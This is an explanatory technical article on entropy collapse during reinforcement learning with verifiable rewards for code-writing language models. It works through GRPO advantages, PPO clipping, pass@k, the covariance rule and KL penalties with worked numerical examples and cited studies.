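# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning of language models, and natural-language planning and tree search as remedies

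## What do entropy, sampling and reinforcement learning mean for a model that writes code?

Entropy collapse is a loss of variety in a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. As engineers train the model on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming problems with tests, its success rate rises, but its answers to any one problem grow more and more alike. This limits further training, because the model learns only from the answers it tries. A user who samples fifty programs in the hope that one will pass also gains little if they are nearly identical. Proposed remedies include changing the training rule, searching over plans in ordinary language before writing any code, and branching partly written answers into a tree.

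### A program as a series of draws

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the software draws an end marker. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, viewed as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

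Suppose a model is writing a Python function that checks whether a list `xs` contains a duplicate, and it has just written the header. For the next token, it might give `seen` a probability of 0.4 (to start a loop that stores elements in a set), `return` 0.3 (to compare the length of the list with the length of its set in a single line), `xs` 0.2 (to sort the list, then compare neighbours) and `for` 0.1 (to compare every pair). The token sampled here determines the algorithm, but most tokens involve no such choice. After `for i in`, for example, `range` might have a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each.

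Temperature, written τ, is a setting that sharpens or flattens these distributions at the moment of sampling. The software divides every logit by τ before the softmax:

p(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. At τ = 1 the four openings keep their probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At τ = 0.2 these become roughly 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.0008, so the model almost never samples the pairwise comparison. At τ = 2 they move closer together, to about 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16. As τ approaches 0, sampling approaches always choosing the most likely token.

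A high temperature does not provide all the variety a model needs, because it acts on every position alike. At τ = 2 the chance of drawing something other than `range` rises from 3% to about 23%, and a program has many positions where only one token makes sense. Yang and colleagues note more generally that temperature does not systematically encourage deep or structural exploration.

### Token entropy, and the entropy of a whole answer

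Token entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token:

H = −Σ_v p(v) · ln p(v)

For the confident position, the term for `range` is 0.97 × 0.030, or about 0.030, and each of the three unlikely tokens adds 0.01 × 4.605, or 0.046. The total entropy is about 0.17 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For the uncertain position, the four terms are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 1.28 nats. Taking the exponential makes these totals easier to interpret. An entropy of 1.28 nats is equivalent to a choice among 3.6 equally likely tokens, and 0.17 nats to a choice among 1.2. The lowest possible entropy is 0, when one token has all the probability. The highest, for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, is about 11.8 nats.

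Training charts usually show the average entropy per token. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes it by averaging over the tokens of each answer and then over a batch of training problems. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) also defines the entropy of a whole answer, which is the expected value of −ln of the probability of the complete text. Since the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, this equals the expected sum of the token entropies, so it tends to grow with length. For example, a model that assigns 99% probability to each of a program's 200 tokens writes that exact program only about 13% of the time.

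Average entropy per token can understate or overstate the variety of approaches in a model's answers. If the duplicate-finding function runs to 100 tokens and the opening token is the only real choice, the whole answer has an entropy of 1.28 nats, an average of 0.013 per token. On a chart, this would look like a policy with no variety left, although four algorithms are still possible. A 1,000-token answer that averages 0.05 nats per token has 50 nats in total, but these may come entirely from variable names and comments. Token entropy is therefore an indirect measure of strategy diversity, the number of different underlying approaches in a set of samples.

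### Learning from test results

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a high reward become more probable. In earlier training on human feedback, the reward came from a second model that had learned to predict people's preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models after pretraining, replaced that model with a verification function and coined the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The function checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and no reward otherwise. For code, the usual check is a set of unit tests, short pieces of code that call the program and compare its output with the expected output.

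A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics with a learned reward model. In a training step for code, the trainer picks a batch of problems, and the current policy samples a group of complete programs, called rollouts, for each one. A test harness runs every program and returns a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. These rewards are converted into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout did than the baseline for its problem. An optimizer then changes the weights to make the tokens of above-average programs more likely and those of below-average programs less likely, and the updated policy samples the next batch of programs. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, while Cui and colleagues sampled 8.

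The advantage of rollout i, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two programs in a group of eight pass, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing program gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. These sum to zero across the group, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 up to rounding. The value for a pass is larger in magnitude because passes are rarer here. If six of the eight had passed, each pass would have received +0.58 and each failure −1.73.

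Older methods obtained the baseline from a separate value network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so it doesn't need that network. But it assigns credit coarsely, because every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. In a passing program, the choice of algorithm, the import lines and a superfluous comment all get +1.73.

### Groups that teach nothing

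If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid 0/0, as *AgentMath* (2025) does. The advantage is then exactly 0 for every rollout, and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. This holds whether the eight passing programs are copies of one idea or eight different algorithms.

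Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how often this happens. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts has equal rewards with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts, the chance that all pass or all fail is under 1% when the pass probability p is 0.5, and 66% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. The same paper also proves that, for pass-or-fail rewards, a single GRPO step on a problem is the difference between the average directions of the passing and failing rollouts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k passes in G rollouts, that multiplier is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is 0.5 for an evenly split group, 0.433 for two passes in eight, and 0 when all rollouts pass or all fail.

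How much this matters depends on the problems. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal at a group size of eight, and 17% at a group size of 64. For about 11% of the problems, either all the recorded attempts were correct or none were, and no group size helps with those. The formula holds for any pass-or-fail check, but these percentages come from mathematics problems and a fixed model, so they can't be assumed to hold for programming. A common response is to discard groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and sample others. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this, and its developers saw the share of problems with only correct answers keep rising during training.

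As a policy loses entropy, its rollouts for a given problem become more alike and tend to pass or fail together, whatever the average solve rate across problems. GRPO can learn nothing from a group whose rollouts all pass or all fail, so this loss of variety increases the number of such groups in training.

### The clipped ratio

Sampling programs and running tests takes a lot of compute, so trainers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the programs. PPO (proximal policy optimization), from which GRPO takes its update rule, accounts for this by dividing the probability that the updated policy gives a token by the probability that the sampling policy gave it. A ratio of 1 means the probability hasn't changed, and 1.5 means the token has become 50% more likely.

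In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) multiply the advantage by this ratio and clip the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. If a token's advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2. For a token that started at a probability of 0.30, that limit is 0.36. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 0.8, which is a probability of 0.24 for the same token. The clip does not apply when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so reversing that move still improves the objective. On seven simulated robot-control tasks, scored so that 0 is the level of an untrained policy and 1 is the best result, the version with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with no clip or other restraint averaged −0.39.

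Clipping limits the incentive to change a token's probability ratio, but not the ratio itself, according to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). All tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token can push another well past its clipping range. The range is also relative to a token's old probability, so it allows much smaller absolute changes for unlikely tokens. In an example from *DAPO*, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive ends, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

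### Measuring success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes the check. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, gave the estimator that has since become standard. Sample n programs for a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c programs that pass, and compute

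pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no passing one. The average over all problems is the reported score. For the group of eight with two passes and k = 4, there are 70 selections, of which 15 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed pass rate of 0.25 and compute 1 − 0.75⁴, which gives 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. They themselves drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

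Their results also show how much repeated sampling, or drawing many independent answers from the same prompt, can help. On 164 hand-written Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature depended on the number of samples, k. For a model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps only when there are many samples. Pass@k assumes that a passing program can be recognised among the samples. The team also had Codex-S, a further-trained version, write 100 programs per problem. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token, without running the tests, solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 77.5% when the tests were used to choose.

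Pass@1 alone doesn't show how much a model will gain from more samples or further training. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 0.50, because extra samples repeat the result of the first. Model B has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each sample. Its pass@1 is 0.20, but its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, and it overtakes model A from the fourth sample on. Model B is also more useful for further training. With groups of eight, about 83% of its groups contain both passes and failures, whereas the rewards within each of model A's groups are all equal, which leaves GRPO no signal to learn from.

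### Entropy collapse

Entropy collapse is the fall of token entropy towards zero during training, as updates concentrate probability on answers that the policy already favoured. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that on average 73% of the entropy loss came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. *DAPO* reports groups of nearly identical responses as a sign of the collapse, and *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, mentions a search agent whose entropy had collapsed by step 30. The collapse limits exploration, which means trying approaches whose value is not yet known. RLVR in this form can reinforce only what the policy samples. If the sorting solution to a problem never appears among the rollouts, it is never tested and earns no reward, however good it is. Petrenko and colleagues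 therefore describe the collapse as a change that raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k. This is a move from something like model B towards something like model A.

In this literature, "collapse" can also refer to a fall in reward. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies runs in which the reward drops below half its earlier value within 50 update steps and stays there for at least ten. In its experiments with two models of about four billion parameters, the onset of reward collapse coincided with a sharp rise in entropy. Higher entropy therefore does not necessarily mean better exploration, and a healthy run has to avoid both a policy that has stopped varying its answers and one whose next-token predictions are increasingly random.

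## Why does reinforcement learning narrow what the model writes?

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO make answers with above-average rewards more likely. The policy's most common answers appear in more rollouts, so training reinforces them more than equally good answers that the policy seldom writes. On problems where these common answers are correct, probability concentrates on them and entropy falls.

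### One update, worked by hand

Suppose a policy has three strategies for a problem and uses A with probability 0.70, B with probability 0.20, and C with probability 0.10. A and B pass the tests, and C fails. We model the choice of strategy as one draw from a softmax over three logits, and average over all possible rollouts instead of sampling a few, so that the arithmetic is exact. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean reward J is 0.9. The advantage, defined here as reward minus mean reward without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, is +0.1 for A and B and −0.9 for C.

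Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the mean reward, which for a softmax is

∂J/∂z_a = p_a · (r_a − J) = p_a · A_a

With a learning rate of 1, each logit therefore moves by probability times advantage.

| Strategy | Old share | Advantage | Change in logit | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.700 | +0.1 | +0.07 | 0.718 |
| B (correct) | 0.200 | +0.1 | +0.02 | 0.195 |
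| C (wrong) | 0.100 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.087 |

Each new share is the old share multiplied by the exponential of its logit change (for example, 0.70 × e^0.07 = 0.751), then rescaled so that the shares sum to 1.

B passes the tests and has a positive advantage, so its logit rises, but its probability falls because a softmax depends only on the differences between logits. B's logit rises by 0.02, less than the probability-weighted average rise of 0.044. That average is higher mostly because A, which is 3.5 times as probable as B, has its logit raised 3.5 times as much. Entropy falls from 0.802 to 0.770 nats.

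Repeating the exact update a little over fifty times brings C down to 1%. By then A's share is about 0.89, B's is about 0.10, and entropy is 0.38 nats. The success rate has risen from 0.90 to 0.99, and B's share has halved.

### The covariance rule

Cui and colleagues derive a general rule for such changes, adapting an earlier proof by Jiacai Liu. It starts from the slope of the entropy with respect to one logit. Raising z_a raises p_a and lowers every other probability in proportion, and working this through the definition of entropy gives

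∂H/∂z_a = −p_a · (ln p_a + H)

For a small update, the total change is roughly the sum of slope times logit change:

ΔH ≈ −Σ_a p_a · (ln p_a + H) · Δz_a

Since H is minus the average of ln p, the bracket measures how far an action's log-probability lies above the average. The sum is therefore a covariance under the policy's own probabilities:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p_a, Δz_a)

Entropy falls when the logits that rise belong to actions that were already likely. Substituting the policy-gradient step, with learning rate η, ties this to the advantage:

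ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln p_a, p_a · A_a)

In the three-strategy example, reinforcing A contributes −0.022 nats, reinforcing B contributes +0.003 and suppressing C contributes −0.014. The sum is −0.032, very close to the exact change.

Each action's contribution raises or lowers entropy depending on whether the action was likely or unlikely before the update and whether its advantage is positive or negative.

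| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | entropy rises | entropy falls |

In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive the same pattern for an update on a single sampled token. Whether entropy rises or falls depends roughly on whether −ln p, where p is the token's probability, is below or above the current entropy, with a correction that depends on the whole distribution. They then ran training with altered clipping for tokens with probabilities above 0.7 or below 0.3, and entropy moved in the predicted direction in all four cases.

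Entropy therefore does not collapse on every problem. If A were the wrong strategy and B and C were correct, the same kind of update would raise entropy from 0.802 to 0.894 nats. The narrowing depends on the policy's favoured answers being mostly correct, which Cui and colleagues found is usually the case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch, treated each whole answer as one action and computed the covariance within each group of rollouts. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easier problems, and its curve had much the same shape as that of the entropy lost at each step. This supports the direction of the rule, though a match in shape is weaker evidence than a match in amount.

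The effect was also very uneven across tokens. At the first training step, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. These few tokens account for much of the pressure on entropy, and several of the algorithms discussed later act only on them.

### From separate logits to a neural network

This derivation gives every action in every context its own adjustable logit, an arrangement known as a tabular softmax. A language model has no such table. Its tokens share weights, so an update that makes `seen` more likely as a variable name may also make `visited` more likely. Theorem 1 of Petrenko and colleagues allows for this:

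ΔH ≈ −α · E[ A(a) · L(a′) · u(a)·u(a′) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and a and a′ are two tokens drawn independently from the policy in the same context. L(a′) is the log-probability of a′ minus the average log-probability, and u(a) is the gradient of ln p(a) with respect to all the weights. The dot product u(a)·u(a′) measures how much a step that raises the probability of a also raises the probability of a′.

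Corollary 1 simplifies this by assuming that the dot product is zero for any two different tokens and that the squared gradient has the same size for every token. The result is

ΔH ∝ −E[ A(a) · L(a) · p(a) ]

which is the covariance rule again. The independence assumption is false even for a plain softmax, where the dot product for strategies A and B is −0.36. The formula survives there because A and L both average to zero, which cancels the extra terms. Nothing guarantees the same cancellation in a network. Both results also rest on a first-order approximation, and they cover only the effect of an update in one context on the entropy in that context. They explain the direction of the change better than its size.

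### More updates from each batch

Each extra update on the same rollouts moves the policy further based on a single batch, which can easily miss a rare strategy. A group of eight rollouts from the example policy contains no B 17% of the time, and further updates on that group can reinforce A but not B.

In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, training with GRPO, using two passes over each batch, reduced entropy by nearly 90%. RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others and makes a single update per batch, reduced it considerably less. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each batch split into one, two or four parts, making one update per part. The model's entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four.

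A third experiment, in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no such difference. Xu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics problems with either eight updates per batch or one. In both runs entropy started near 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and approached zero. The learning rate may explain the disagreement. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used a rate 2.83 times as high for single-update training, whereas Jin and colleagues kept other settings fixed. If the higher rate also applied to this single-update run, each update was larger, which would offset the smaller number of updates. Extra updates can speed up the collapse, but the single-update run shows that they are not necessary for it.

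### Clipping removes some updates and keeps others

PPO's clip has no effect on the first update from a batch, because every probability ratio is then 1. On later updates it acts mainly on unlikely tokens, because the clipping range is relative to a token's old probability. The upper limit therefore tends to keep unlikely tokens from becoming more likely, which would have raised entropy, and the lower limit tends to keep them from becoming even less likely, which would have lowered it. Xu and colleagues found this pattern when they estimated the effect of clipped tokens on entropy during training.

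Jin and colleagues tested the limits separately, with these results:

| Allowed ratio | Reported entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.20 (default) | 0.018 |
| 0.80 to 1.28 | 0.539 |
| 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |

Raising the upper clipping limit prevented the entropy collapse, while lowering the lower limit made it slightly worse. Removing clipping left more entropy than the default symmetric range did, so in this setting the symmetric range itself added to the narrowing.

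Petrenko and colleagues also present clipping as a safeguard. They state in Theorem 2 that PPO keeps the new entropy in a context between (1 − ε_low) and (1 + ε_high) times the old entropy, a change of at most 20% either way with the default settings. Their proof requires the ratio of every possible token to stay inside the clipping range, but clipping doesn't ensure this because it only removes gradients once a ratio is already outside.

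The three-strategy example gives a counterexample if the step in the first update, where the clip is inactive, is ten times as large. The shares become 0.832, 0.144 and 0.024, so C's ratio is 0.24, below the limit of 0.8. Entropy falls to 0.522 nats, below the theorem's floor of 0.641. The same paper also reports tokens whose ratios exceed the limits in practice. The inequality holds for updates that keep every ratio in range, but not for PPO in general. Even where it holds, it would not prevent a collapse, because ten successive losses of 20% leave only 11% of the original entropy.

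### Rounding errors in the ratio

Numerical precision also affects the ratio. Language-model training commonly uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant decimal digits, and some standard software rounds log-probabilities to this format before computing the ratio. A token with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of about −4.6, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.031 apart, so rounding the old and new values can shift the ratio by as much as 3%.

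These errors go up as often as down, but the exponential that turns a difference of logarithms into a ratio enlarges upward errors more than downward ones. Petrenko and colleagues prove that the computed ratio is therefore too high on average. Reinforced tokens reach the upper limit too early and suppressed tokens reach the lower limit too late, and both effects tend to lower entropy. By their formula, however, the bias for a token with probability 0.01 is only about 0.008%, much smaller than the random error.

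The bias is small, but their measurements suggest that it matters. With rounding, more tokens crossed the upper clipping limit and fewer crossed the lower one, although the clipping outcome changed for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. The team then kept the log-probabilities in full precision and switched training to float16, which has three more bits of precision. They tested these changes on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a raised upper clipping limit, using AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps. Averaged over three runs, entropy collapsed before the two changes and rose rapidly after them. The switch to float16 also reduced mismatches between the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them, so the upward bias can't explain the whole difference. Some reported collapses may still have been caused more by number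 formats than by the learning rule.

### Which tokens and which problems

Jin and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. An update on such a token raises its probability and lowers that of the alternatives. Since the policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely, the distribution sharpens. When the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability of the sampled token, which is usually a likely one, and raises that of the rest, so the distribution flattens.

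They tested this by training with only non-negative advantages, which ended with entropy at 0.015 nats, and with only non-positive advantages, which ended at 0.884. This is strong evidence for their setting, but negative advantages don't always preserve variety. They do when they fall on common mistakes, but suppressing a rare mistake reduces variety. In the three-strategy example, C was already unlikely, so suppressing it accounts for more than a third of the entropy-lowering effect.

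The choice of training problems also affects entropy. From about 17,000 mathematics problems, the same team built smaller sets, either at random or with a clustering method expected to give less variety. Smaller sets produced lower entropy. At equal size, the clustered sets produced lower entropy than the random ones, except at 5,031 problems. The comparison at equal size is better evidence for an effect of diversity, because a smaller set also repeats each problem more often in a run of a given length. These experiments used only mathematics training data. The team reports similar findings with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

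### Entropy flow

Most of these factors alter the balance between updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it, which Xu and colleagues call entropy flow. They estimate the entropy change due to each generated token, then add up the increases and the decreases separately. In their GRPO runs, the decreases far outweighed the increases during the first 50 steps, when most of the entropy disappeared. The net flow then approached zero as entropy levelled off near its minimum. A flow near zero can therefore mean either a healthy balance or a policy with little entropy left to lose.

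The estimated flow's size is less reliable than its sign. The covariance rule weights each token's contribution by its probability p, but Xu and colleagues follow an earlier approximation that uses (1 − p)² instead. For the three strategies, with a learning rate of 1, this approximation predicts that entropy falls by 0.102 nats, when it actually falls by 0.032, and attributes almost all of the drop to C. The two formulas agree on which tokens raise or lower entropy but not on how much, which affects any algorithm that uses the estimates to rebalance training.

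### Does the objective itself favour concentration?

Mean reward is a weighted sum, J = Σ p(y) · r(y), over all possible answers y. It includes no term for keeping alternatives. If answer A earns a reward of 1 and answer B earns 0.99, the best policy always gives A. If both earn 1, mixing them evenly scores no higher than always giving one of them.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that learning then breaks the tie in favour of whichever answer is ahead. For a softmax over outcomes, with continuous gradient ascent on mean reward, they prove that

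d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j

For A and B the right-hand side is 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.05, and one update did multiply their ratio by e^0.05, from 3.50 to 3.68. A larger share leads to a larger update, which increases the share further. The paper concludes that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, regardless of the exploration method, entropy regularization or optimization algorithm.

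The ratio between A and B grows exponentially only while the gap between their update signals persists. With pass-or-fail rewards, that gap equals the difference in their shares multiplied by the policy's failure rate, so it shrinks as C disappears. This is why more than fifty updates raised the ratio only from 3.5 to about 9.

The optimization algorithm matters too. Natural policy gradient, a method that adjusts each step for the shape of the policy's distribution, moves each logit by the advantage alone, without the factor p. The logits of A and B would then both rise by 0.1, so the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 3.5, and B's share would rise from 0.200 to 0.213. Entropy would still fall, to 0.675 nats, because C would shrink much faster. Entropy can therefore fall because wrong answers are being removed, even as every correct strategy becomes more likely.

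The optimizers used for language models match neither idealized method, so the strength of the effect has to be measured. Sinha and colleagues built a small grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Samples from GRPO reached both destinations early in training, but by the end nearly all of them went to the one with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. If the destinations stand for strategies and the paths for ways of writing them, a strategy that can be written in more ways has an advantage unrelated to its quality. The grid is far simpler than a programming task, but it isolates the mechanism, because neither a difference in reward nor a failure to discover the other destination can explain the result.

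### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

A common restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model, usually the base model, as a reference, and maximizes

mean reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers from the policy. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives the best policy for this objective:

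π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Two answers with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference. If the three-strategy policy were the reference and β were 0.1, the probability of C would fall almost to zero, while A and B would end up at 0.78 and 0.22. The penalty therefore determines the split between equally rewarded answers, which mean reward alone does not, and complete collapse is no longer optimal for any positive β.

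The KL penalty can't make the policy more varied than the reference model among equally good answers. A correct strategy that the base model almost never uses stays almost as rare relative to the others. The penalty also preserves less variety when rewards differ. With β, the penalty's weight, at 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two strategies' probabilities by about 22,000. A large β avoids this but restricts learning. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy solves it 96% of the time with β at 0.1 but only 0.7% of the time with β at 0.5.

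Actual training may not optimize this objective. Computing the divergence exactly would require summing over every possible text, so trainers estimate it from the rollouts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators, each placed in either the reward or the training loss. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but putting it in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty adds only noise. GRPO's usual version puts the other estimator in the loss, which gives a biased gradient. At each token position, its average is the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the optimum above does not apply.

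In tests on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO's version trained stably despite its bias, whereas using the plain log-ratio in the loss made training unstable at several values of β. The configuration with the correct gradient produced better-performing models. The tests measured accuracy and stability, not which version preserves more strategies.

A KL penalty may not keep a model's answers varied. Sinha and colleagues used one when training models with GRPO on three kinds of reasoning problem, each with a known, finite set of valid answers. Samples from the trained models covered only 16%, 32% and 10% of those answers. The study compared trained models with each other, so its results don't establish how much coverage the training removed. Cui and colleagues found that the penalty held entropy steady, but models trained with it performed worse than those trained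 without it.

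## What does the narrowing cost?

A fall in entropy is harmful if training stalls because the policy has stopped exploring, or if the policy no longer produces correct programs that a user could have found by drawing more samples. The fall does no harm by itself. A policy that solved every problem with one reliable program would have very low entropy, and more entropy would not improve it.

### Accuracy as a function of entropy

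Cui and colleagues found that accuracy rises on much the same schedule as entropy falls. The first 200 of 2,400 update steps used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the gain in accuracy on validation problems. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training added little accuracy.

They then fitted a curve to the results:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is the validation accuracy, H is the average token entropy, and a and b are positive constants for a given model and dataset. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the curve gives an accuracy of 0.27 at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 0.34 at 0.25 nats and 0.40 at zero. The value at zero entropy, b − a, is the predicted ceiling for that model and dataset. A policy whose entropy has fallen to 0.05 nats has an accuracy of 0.39 and can gain only one more percentage point.

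The team also used the curve to predict the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models, estimating a and b from the first 36 training steps and predicting the next 200. The root-mean-square error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. For final accuracy, it was 0.5 in mathematics and 1.9 in code. Three algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, gave the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the constants depend more on the model and the data than on the algorithm. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the constants also changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size.

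A good fit does not show that losing entropy produces the accuracy. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, and a smooth curve with two constants can fit many pairs of quantities like that. A harder test would be whether the law predicts accuracy better than a forecast based on the accuracy curve alone. Cui and colleagues doubt that the law is universal, because other teams saw different entropy patterns when they started from different models or trained on answers the current policy didn't generate. The law also describes runs without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling to entropy running out, not to reinforcement learning itself, but their results with a KL penalty showed that keeping entropy up isn't enough to raise the ceiling.

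### Entropy over the whole run

Test accuracy may depend more on entropy throughout training than on entropy at the end. Petrenko and colleagues summed the average token entropy at every training step up to a given checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. This sum tracked test accuracy better than the final entropy did. Runs whose entropy collapsed early scored worse, while runs that differed only in their last steps scored about the same. The pattern was stronger on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, than on AIME, a US mathematics competition. The team suspects that Qwen3's developers had already optimized the models heavily for AIME, which would leave less to discover.

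This correlation has several possible explanations. Accumulated entropy can only grow as a run continues, and accuracy usually grows too, so checkpoints from a single run will show a correlation even if entropy has no effect. Comparing different runs avoids that problem, but the algorithms also differed in their clipping and in how they computed advantages, and those differences could explain the correlation. Improving accuracy could also be the cause rather than the effect, if a policy that is still making progress keeps its entropy for longer.

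A second experiment comes closer to testing the cause. The team trained Qwen3-8B on AIME or AppWorld, then continued training the best checkpoint on the other task. Models first trained with GRPO, which had lost most of their entropy, learned poorly in the second stage, much worse than models first trained with DAPO or the team's own entropy-preserving method. The result held in both directions, with three runs for each curve. The checkpoints still differed in more than entropy, but a policy that has stopped exploring would be expected to retrain poorly, and accuracy on the first task doesn't reveal this problem.

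However, a high score does not require explicit entropy control. The team's best AppWorld results, 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one, came from Qwen3-32B trained with plain RLOO in float16.

### The pass@k crossover

For a user who draws many samples, the relevant comparison is between the trained model and its base model at the same number of samples, k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares them on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

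The programming tests covered two trained models, DeepCoder-14B and CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B, the second of which had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 competition problems. Both showed the same pattern as in mathematics on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competitive-programming problems. The smaller model also showed it on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with extra tests. Code suits this comparison because a program almost never passes a full set of unit tests by luck, whereas a wrong argument in mathematics can end in the right number.

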